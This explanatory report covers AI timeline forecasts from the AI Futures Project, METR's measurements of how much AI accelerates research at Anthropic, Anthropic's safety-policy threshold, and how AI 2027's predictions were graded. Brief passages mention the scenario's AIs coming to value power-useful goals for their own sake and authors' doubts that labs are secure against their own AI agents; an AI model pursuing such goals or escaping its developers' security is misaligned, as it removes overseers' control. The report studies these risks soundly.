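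The AI Futures Project prefers to track taste because it expects a shortage of chips to make running extra copies much less useful than choosing better experiments. The drawback is that researchers have very few measurements of taste, while they have measured software efficiency, if imperfectly, for years.

### Lower bars for the milestones

The new milestones mostly have similar names to AI 2027's, but some are much easier to reach.

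| | AI 2027 | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Superhuman coder: matches the best engineer at 30 times the speed, with 30 copies for each human engineer | AC: on its own, gets as much done as the lab's human coders would without AI |
| AI research | SAR: matches the best researcher, with the same 30-fold advantages | SAR: matches the lab's human researchers if all of them were as skilled as the best one |
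| All cognitive work | No separate milestone | TED-AI: at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | ASI: twice as far above the best human as that person is above the median professional | ASI: essentially the same |

The AC can use 5% of the lab's compute, and the SAR can use 1% for its research decisions because people currently spend less time on those than on coding. The more concrete test for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is whether it could do 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. It must be able to do any tenth of those jobs at once with half the country's AI compute.

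An AC arrives earlier than a superhuman coder would, and is further from superintelligence. With Lifland's settings, 38% of simulated takeoffs from the superhuman coder are at least as fast as AI 2027's median of about a year. Only 26% of those starting from the AC reach superintelligence within a year.

### The chance of a fast takeoff

Lifland adjusted the model's results to allow for things it leaves out. These were his December 2025 figures for the time from AC to ASI.

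| | Model | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Under one year | 26% | 30% |
| Under three years | 43% | 60% |

The largest adjustment raises the probability of a takeoff lasting between one and three years from 17% to 30%. Lifland expects AI to help design and build chips and to automate much of the economy, neither of which the model includes. Both take longer than improving software but could matter a great deal within three years. Like Davidson, he also thinks a lab with abundant labour would move to research that needs fewer experiments.

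If Lifland still gives a taste-only singularity a 38% chance, at least 22 points of his 60% must come from cases without one. So someone could rule out a taste-only singularity and still expect superintelligence within three years of the AC, with new hardware providing the rest of the progress needed.

Kokotajlo also shifted his takeoff forecast towards the fast end, although he trusts the model less on takeoff than on timelines. He didn't expect 2026 to bring much evidence about takeoff, and thought disputes over how to model it mattered more than the exact settings.

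In August 2026, when the simulation began to include training runs, Lifland again adjusted his own forecast towards a faster takeoff because of hardware. Brendan Halstead, who had joined the forecast, accounted for hardware by capping the gap between AC and TED-AI in each simulated run, with the cap chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. That rule by itself guarantees at least a 25% chance of TED-AI within two years of the AC and at least a 50% chance within five. Halstead also gave each simulated run a 25% chance of having a minimum gap of six months, in case real research has delays that nobody has thought of.

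A larger change came in November, after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. From this estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by then. When the forecasters kept only the simulated runs that matched it, the median date for a SAR was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because progress accelerated less steeply in the remaining runs.

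All the forecasters now expect a SAR in 2027 and give a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows down. They therefore think AI is quite likely to go from replacing AI researchers to matching experts in nearly every field within months.

The February date is less well supported than the forecasters' general conclusion that the SAR is close. It comes from a small, unusual set of runs of a model that had just been badly wrong, for reasons the forecasters hadn't worked out. In the typical run that matched, AI had the taste of a median researcher by September 2026, so better tests of taste could show whether those runs are realistic. Lifland and colleagues also tried simpler methods, most of which put the SAR between July 2027 and mid-2028.

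### Coding uplift as a starting point

By August 2026 the forecasters were estimating when the AC would arrive by extrapolating coding uplift, meaning the labour uplift of a company's software engineers. They considered this better than extrapolating the time horizon.

The simple version has three inputs. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI was making engineers 2 times as productive, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. The forecasters use the excess because an uplift of 1 means no help at all. The calculation is:

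1. The excess is 2 − 1 = 1 today and has to reach 20 − 1 = 19.
2. Going from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings.
3. At five months each, they take about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

An uplift of 20 is plausible even though an AC only has to match the human coders by itself. By the time AI can do even the hardest parts of the coding as well as those people, it will be far faster at the rest of it. Engineers working with such an AI would get much more done than either could alone. The full model's median uplift is 32.

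The next table changes one of Kokotajlo's inputs at a time.

| Input changed | Months from August 2026 | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 10 months | 42 | March 2030 |
| An AC needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

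The required uplift affects the forecast least, which is the main advantage of using uplift rather than time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32 delays the predicted arrival by less than four months, whereas the forecasters' uncertainty about the required time horizon shifted the date by years.

The doubling time matters more, and it comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff. The reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the model behind the last figure, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it further, to five months, because two researchers he respects, Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, thought growth was slower. If employees have always exaggerated the excess by the same factor, the starting uplift is too high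 but the doubling time is still right.

Halstead worried that AI might keep getting better at technical work while its honesty and judgement improved more slowly, and that engineers would then have to spend their time checking it. Growth in uplift could slow even as benchmark scores kept rising.

The full model uses the current uplift and its growth rate to calculate how the remaining coding tasks are spread from easy to hard, and then when AI will be able to do all of them. The excess grows roughly exponentially until the AC is close, then speeds up. A third method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which so far has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

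Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave him nearly the same date for the AC. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but he chose the inputs for all three methods, and the forecasters admit they may have subconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their existing views. The methods also share the rest of the model, so an error there would affect all of them.

### What has to be true for both

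A forecast that AI will arrive early and then take off quickly depends on several assumptions. The table shows what follows if only one of them is false.

| Assumption | If it is false |
|---|---|
| AI keeps getting better at coding at about its recent pace until no coding task needs a person | Late arrival, though takeoff could still be fast |
| Compute and useful training data keep growing quickly until then | Late arrival, and perhaps a slower takeoff |
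| AI has nearly human research taste by the time it can do all the coding | Early AC, then a long wait for a SAR |
| More labour can partly make up for a shortage of chips | Early AC that speeds up research only a little |
| Taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find | Early SAR and a burst of progress, which then slows to the pace set by new chips |
| Labs can train improved models quickly, and few steps have to wait for others | Early SAR, but a takeoff of years instead of months |
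| An AI that excels at AI research can soon do other work as well | Rapid progress in AI research, with superintelligence much later |
| Companies and governments don't deliberately slow down | Later arrival, slower takeoff or both, depending on when they act |

Multiplying the probabilities of these assumptions as if they were independent would understate the chance that they all hold. An AI that learns quickly from little data, for example, would probably improve faster at both coding and research taste. In the December simulations, the ratio of successive doublings was below AI 2027's 0.7 in about 17% of all runs, but in 35% of the runs where a superhuman coder arrived in 2027.

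The forecasters partly built this link into the model by specifying that taste should tend to improve fast in runs where coding does. That's a reasonable guess, but the simulation can't be evidence for it. If the two skills turn out to be unrelated, an early AC is weaker evidence of how soon a SAR will follow.

METR's simpler model doesn't assume full automation of coding or superhuman taste, but in most of its simulations AI still becomes 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035. Because the model relies on continued growth in compute, it better supports a later arrival driven by hardware than an explosion in software alone.

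Many sceptics doubt the forecast's step from AI research to all other work. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with long timelines often accept that AI may automate AI research but doubt that TED-AI will follow soon, because AI would need data from fields where nobody can collect it quickly. The AI Futures Model treats TED-AI as a further milestone on the same path and converts research ability into general ability using what the AI Futures Project calls a very rough translation.

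Tadepalli hasn't decided how serious the data problem is, but argues that METR's findings at Anthropic can't settle the question because they concern only the speed of AI research. The objection therefore applies fully to the November forecast of TED-AI but hardly at all to the forecast of a SAR. A better test would be whether a lab whose research has sped up also improves faster at work it can't check by computer.

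## How much AI speeds up AI research today

The AI Futures Project's newest forecasts start from an estimate of how much AI already helps the people who build it. Published figures on this measure three different things: the share of an activity that AI performs (such as the percentage of a company's code it writes), labour uplift, and the speed of overall progress.

AI can write most of a company's code and still hardly speed up its research. In a ten-day project, people might spend three days writing code, three days choosing experiments and interpreting the results, and four days waiting for the experiments to run. If AI writes 80% of the code, it saves 2.4 days, but people spend half of that time explaining what they want and checking the code. They work 4.8 days instead of six, a labour uplift of 1.25. The project takes 8.8 days instead of ten, so research goes 1.14 times as fast. If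 compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency used to grow threefold, effective compute now grows only about 6% faster, measured in orders of magnitude per year.

An AI could also speed up a lab a good deal without writing any code, for example by reliably persuading researchers not to run their worst experiments.

### Two trials with software developers

METR has measured uplift directly by deciding at random which tasks developers may use AI for. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They thought AI had made them faster, overestimating its effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. The slowdown is out of date because the tools have changed so much, but the misjudgement still matters because so many later figures come from asking people how much faster they are with AI.

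METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks from their own projects and described each task before learning whether they could use AI for it. METR published the results in February (METR 2026).

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 times |
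| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 times |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 times |

Both of the newer intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these figures. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, especially after METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

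Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up and one 20-hour task that it cuts to two hours. With AI, the list takes 22 hours instead of 40, so the developer works 1.8 times as fast. If the developer leaves the long task out of the trial, METR finds no speed-up.

The timings were also flawed because some developers ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't say how long any one task had taken. Developers were also less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the method as no longer reliable. Even a perfect trial of this kind would only measure labour uplift for people maintaining open-source software in late 2025, a different setting from research at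 a frontier lab a year later.

### Faster work and more valuable work

After the trials ran into problems, METR returned to surveys, this time with a more careful approach. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, and it published the results in May. The survey separated the speed of people's work from its value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would have taken a week by hand. The work is much faster, but it adds little to the research if the dashboard isn't important.

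The median worker in METR's survey reported that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. When the same wording was used for each date, respondents put the value multiplier at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 by March 2027. Value is closer to the labour uplift that matters for AI progress, so a company that asks its staff only about speed will probably overestimate that uplift.

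Even the value figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the misjudgement in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both were overstating their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply.

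Companies' internal surveys have had similar weaknesses. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small and the questions were coarse. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers instead of asking individuals about themselves.

### What the companies count

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Neither figure measures research speed, but the second allows a rough estimate of labour uplift.

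Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, made that conversion in July and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' productivity at Anthropic, provided that each line of code was as useful and concise as before (Kwa 2026). The simplest version of the calculation gives code and all other research inputs equal weight and holds the other inputs constant. Eight times as much code then produces about 2.8 times as much research, because 2.8 is roughly the square root of eight.

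The estimate depends heavily on this proviso. If AI uses twice as many lines to do the same job, the eight becomes four and the uplift falls to 2. If half of the remaining code is also for things nobody would have bothered to build by hand, the uplift falls to 1.4. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the estimate.

Agents have also multiplied faster than people can supervise them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Output per person rose as employees adopted new tools, but even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Wilmers and colleagues identify human attention as the new bottleneck. Halstead feared a similar problem would slow the growth of coding uplift.

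In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three figures for companies to publish: how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its compute. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that Anthropic's own result for the first figure had risen from 1% to 26%. This is the share of work that Claude does with only high-level supervision from people.

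The share of research Claude leads is a better measure than lines of code because it covers more of the job. Benjamin Todd extended the trend and found that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might be doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the measure doesn't show which parts of the research Claude leads. That autumn, METR reported that AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". Both can be true if the quarter Claude leads is mostly the easier work, and the remaining three-quarters may then take longer than the trend suggests.

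The figures on experiments and compute use in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* are even harder to translate into speed. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also announced goals of an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Because these goals are for what AI can do, a lab could reach either one and still speed up only modestly if a shortage of chips delayed its experiments.

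### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence on overall speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at the company, from August 12 to October 29. It held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team never tried the unreleased models itself.

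Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that most of the METR team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. A twofold speed-up was more than some well-informed people had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026.

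The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates the real uncertainty because it accounts for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models or METR's assumptions about the relative difficulty of the benchmark tasks. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Many of the benchmarks are also close to saturated, which makes differences between the newest models harder to measure.

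Unreleased models made an important difference to the result. METR dated each model from the day most employees could use it, because it could help with research from then on, even if it was never released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that these internal models rule out a single jump in progress with Claude Mythos followed by a return to the old rate, a possibility that the released models alone leave open. It also notes that recent additions raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

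When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make its later progress look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make comparing their scores misleading. The first seems at least as likely, since Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was relatively slow, which makes later progress look faster by comparison. METR examined only one company from the inside, so the 1.4 doesn't show how much AI was helping at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

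### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

AI progress can speed up without help from automated researchers. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, when AI was contributing very little to AI research. The acceleration came from people finding a good new way to train models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause. By October 2026, METR's tentative guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone was making progress 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast, depending on whether the effects of the different causes multiply or add.

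One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and now they try far more of them. One would expect this kind of gain from faster coding, and it should shrink once researchers have enough code to use all their chips. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, and the 80% figure is a subjective estimate.

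This judgement is also the hardest part of the assessment to check. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the reasons for the judgement. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that could help other developers accelerate. METR listed what it had seen but couldn't describe, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

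METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens for the analysis. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from the company, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also admitted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer.

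None of this gives much reason to think METR misreported what it saw, but an outsider can verify only part of the argument. The public evidence makes a real acceleration likely, and the index alone puts it anywhere from slight to nearly threefold. Readers have to trust METR's judgement that AI is the main cause.

### The labour uplift behind a doubling

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the speed of overall progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

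If training compute is growing at the same rate as before, all the extra speed has to come from software, which must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress. If labour and experiments matter equally to software research, and the supply of experiments is no better than before, AI has to multiply research labour by roughly the square of the software speed-up.

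The table applies this to METR's range. It assumes that compute grows 4.5-fold a year, that software efficiency previously doubled every 4.5 months, and that AI caused the whole speed-up.

| Speed-up in overall progress | Speed-up in software needed | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 1.4 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 21 |

Cotra raises the uplift needed for a doubling to about 10, because a lab that has been moving fast for months has also used up its easier ideas faster. An uplift of 10 means that each researcher works as though every day were ten days long. That is more than a lab would gain from having ten times as many researchers, since ten researchers rarely get ten times as much done as one.

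Anthropic's staff gave a similar number in informal emoji polls on Slack that October, saying on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which seems right given how badly people have judged their own speed before. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median gain in value was between half and two-thirds of the gain in speed. The same discount would reduce 12 to between 6 and 8, which is still enough for something close to a doubling.

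The lower rows of evidence are also consistent with each other. Kwa's central calculation gave an uplift of 2.8 for the spring of 2026, which by this arithmetic would speed up overall progress by a factor of just under 1.4. An uplift of 8 or more by October would then require either very rapid improvement within half a year or extra help with research tasks other than coding, which Kwa left out. Choosing between these two explanations would be easier if Anthropic had published the evidence on each stage of its research.

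### The August report and the two-times threshold

The version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect in July 2026 treats a doubling of the company's overall rate of progress as a warning sign if the acceleration is plausibly linked to AI automating research. The baseline is the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much, and the threshold applies whether Anthropic observes these conditions or expects them.

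In August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The private version of Anthropic's report gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

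METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its threshold by then, and that the public report understated how much AI was speeding up research. The report put the speedup at less than a factor of two, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

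METR is right about this. Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, and most of its private doubts were reasons to worry less. But someone reading that sentence could easily have imagined a speed-up of 1.2 or 1.3. The most important thing to report was that the estimate was just short of two, because the rule depends on whether the speed-up has reached two.

Cotra read METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Days earlier, the company had told prospective investors in a securities filing that it might do so imminently. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, but based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

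Anthropic and METR therefore hold slightly different positions. The difference doesn't affect whether Anthropic has crossed the policy's threshold, because expected progress counts just as observed progress does. But it matters to anyone using the filing as a measurement. METR's doubling is relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been slow, while the policy's baseline is the fastest rate Anthropic had sustained without much help from AI. Someone could accept METR's figure in full and still doubt that observed progress had met the policy's test.

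### Work without a clear answer

METR's conclusion covers tasks with clear instructions and results that can be graded. Labs can train directly on such tasks, and benchmarks consist mostly of them, so progress on them may be faster than on other tasks. Epoch AI made the same reservation about the 2024 acceleration, which it measured mainly in programming and mathematics.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the central finding significant but thinks it is unclear how well it applies to more complex work. In AI research, a model that solves every well-posed problem could still leave people to decide which problems to pose. The doubt is larger outside research, because nobody has shown that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast at running a business or managing a long negotiation.

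A lab could have experts score several generations of its models on vague, month-long projects, to see whether those scores also started rising twice as fast after October 2025. But such projects are slow and expensive to judge, and a single generation of models may now last only a few months.

### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

METR compared the average rate of progress in two periods, so its result could describe a lab that has moved to a new, steady speed or one that is still accelerating. Even a steady doubled speed requires labour uplift to keep rising, because ideas get harder to find. Neither case shows that Anthropic's progress would speed up even if its compute stopped growing, since its stock of chips grew throughout.

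In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner, but has become only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. An explosion requires a loop in which better models supply much more research labour, the labour increases total research effort even though compute for experiments is limited, and the extra effort produces better models.

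He thinks the evidence for the first step is now much stronger, because a moderate rise in benchmark scores seems to have brought a large rise in labour. On the second, he argues that progress roughly doubled even though only labour had grown unusually fast, which rules out the strictest views of the compute bottleneck. He learned least about the third. Some of the acceleration may have come from research being easier than expected, as it was when labs discovered how much reinforcement learning could do. That would mean a given amount of effort produces more progress than he had thought, though only a little more if AI labour was the main cause of the acceleration.

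The second step is still the weakest. A tenfold rise in labour speeds up software research by nearly the same amount whether the eventual ceiling is low or very high, and METR's range for Anthropic is much too wide to show which is right. Davidson agrees that compute could still become a bottleneck a little later, which he had always thought was the most plausible version of the objection.

METR reported no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Davidson counts this as some evidence against the worry that software gains depend on ever larger training runs. Others will find this evidence hard to weigh because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Davidson is still unsure whether acceleration will become self-sustaining, but he thinks fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even if it doesn't.

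## How the forecasts have been read, scored and revised

METR's findings led the AI Futures Project to publish its fourth forecast in under a year. Many readers have misunderstood the changes between forecasts. The group forecasts several milestones, and the year in the title of AI 2027, its most famous date, was earlier than the authors' median forecasts.

### The most likely year and the median

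The mode of a forecast is the most likely year for arrival. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival has a 50% chance of having happened. The two can be years apart.

Suppose someone gives a superhuman coder a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 17% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the other 47% spread over later decades. The mode is 2027 and the median is 2030, but the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is only 22%.

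Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained on their website that the year in their title was a mode, meaning the single most likely year. Lifland told AXRP that they tried to write what they thought most likely on the big questions, such as how far governments would get involved. They then had to fill in details that were each unlikely. In the story, for example, the AIs come to value things that are useful for almost any goal, and value them for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving that outcome a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. A story written this way will get many details wrong even if it gets the general course of events right.

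### How 2027 became 2034

When the AI Futures Project released its new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported that the group had backed away from its earlier forecast. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists that article among several with substantial errors.

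The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old forecast's mode with the new model's prediction at median settings, which is bound to look like a delay. They also presented the forecast on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, although the site defaulted to Lifland's settings, which give later dates. The Guardian, the Daily Mirror and the magazine Inc. implied that the authors had once been confident about 2027.

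These mistakes were still circulating in October, when *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. The same article later gives 2034 as his date for superintelligence, a different milestone.

According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, Kokotajlo's AGI median was 2028 when AI 2027 came out and December 2030 in January 2026, a shift of about two and a half years, not seven. By October he had moved his forecasts earlier twice.

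The authors accept some of the blame because they gave little prominence to their old medians and their new mode. They have since made Kokotajlo's settings the default on the website. But the title of their November 2026 post, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", is easy to misread in the same way. The post gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top experts at nearly everything before 2028.

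Two of the group's dates are comparable only if they refer to the same milestone. In April 2025, Lifland's two models gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder (SC), his own median was 2030, and his median for AGI was 2031. A reporter who treated the 2027 and 2031 dates as forecasts of the same milestone could report a four-year delay, although both came from Lifland at the same time. The newer Automated Coder (AC) milestone is easier to achieve than SC. The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) comes after AC, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), the group's current definition of AGI, comes later still.

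Forecasts can also differ in their conditions. Until August 2026, the forecasters hadn't agreed on whether their dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. Some assumed that nobody would, although the group's supporting documents implied the opposite. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* resolved this by basing the dates on development going as fast as is technically feasible.

### A pace for each prediction

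In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) scored the story's first nine months. It estimated a pace for each numerical prediction, where 1 means that reality is keeping up with the story and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. For example, the story's leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached it by October, after about six months, which is a pace of roughly a third.

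They concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the story, AI takes over coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and superintelligence arrives around the end of that year, 33 months after publication. If the whole story ran at 65% of its predicted pace, these events would come about 32 and 51 months after publication.

| Pace | AI takes over coding | Superintelligence |
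|---|---|---|
| As in the story | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | July 2029 |

After allowing for slower growth in training compute and research staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the projection for a 65% pace to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's own median forecast for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

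The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about compute, where the story had done well, so the predictions were averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gave results from 58% to 66%. Averaging all 15 directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The forecasters were right to use categories when scoring their forecast, because most of the uncertainty about AI timelines concerns what a given amount of compute will be able to do, and good forecasts of compute shouldn't dominate the score. Using categories also made their own forecast look worse, which counts in their favour.

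In a note added to the original post, Lifland and Kokotajlo used new data to raise their estimate of the pace from 65% to about 75% as of July 2026. Their August update gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. It also left out some predictions that had come due long before, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025 and the compute figures for late 2025. Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace, but it means the rise from 65% to the August range partly reflects a change in which predictions were counted.

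### Hits and misses

The next table shows some of the individual results.

| AI 2027's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain |
| The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The top American companies were 0 to 2 months apart |
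| Coding agents start to transform programming in 2025 | Broadly right, and the agents may have been a little more reliable than in the story |
| In mid-2026, China's best models are about six months behind | About four months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index |
| In mid-2026, China merges its AI projects and makes compute a top priority | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| By mid-2026, the leading company can protect its models from criminal gangs and disgruntled staff | The authors doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI is secure against its own AI agents |

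Progress on time horizons has been either on schedule or a third slower than forecast, depending on which version of the forecast one grades. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as on a typical path in the April 2025 model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027. It grew only 0.66 times as fast as on the published graph, which contained an error.

Readers found further misses. One pointed out that companies were releasing their best coding models within about a month, while in the story OpenBrain keeps its models to itself for much longer. The authors agreed and said they had forgotten to mention it.

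Their largest error by August was in predicting how much the public would care about AI. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase. AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier, so they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. They may be right, but replacing a measure because it gave a surprising result would make the forecast hard to prove wrong.

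The score for how much AI speeds up software research was also poor, but mainly because the estimated starting point had dropped. AI 2027 predates METR's finding that AI slowed experienced developers down. After that result, the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate for early 2025, so its estimate for the end of 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the start of the year. In replies to readers, it suggested that this arguably made the grade too harsh, because AI had improved a lot over the year even if it had started from a lower level.

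### Scores from other people

Forecasters who grade their own predictions choose which claims to count and judge whether vague ones, such as that agents would be "impressive in theory" but unreliable, have come true. Lifland and Kokotajlo published their spreadsheet, so others can check the numbers, but their judgments about whether the story's descriptions came true are harder to check.

An early outside assessment reached a similar result. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that the predictions for August 2025 had come true in September, weeks rather than months late. The story had been out for only four months in August, so a one-month delay means events moved at 80% of the predicted pace, which is closer to 65% than the short delay suggests.

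FutureSearch, which had contributed its own estimates to AI 2027, took the opposite view of that autumn. Looking back after six months, FutureSearch (2025) recalled predicting that superhuman coders would take about three times as long as the other forecasters thought. It quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who, when asked what was holding coding agents back, answered, "Actually making it work." FutureSearch's median for the superhuman coder was 2033, so its forecast cannot be judged yet. Over the following year, coding agents improved faster than that autumn's pessimism suggested.

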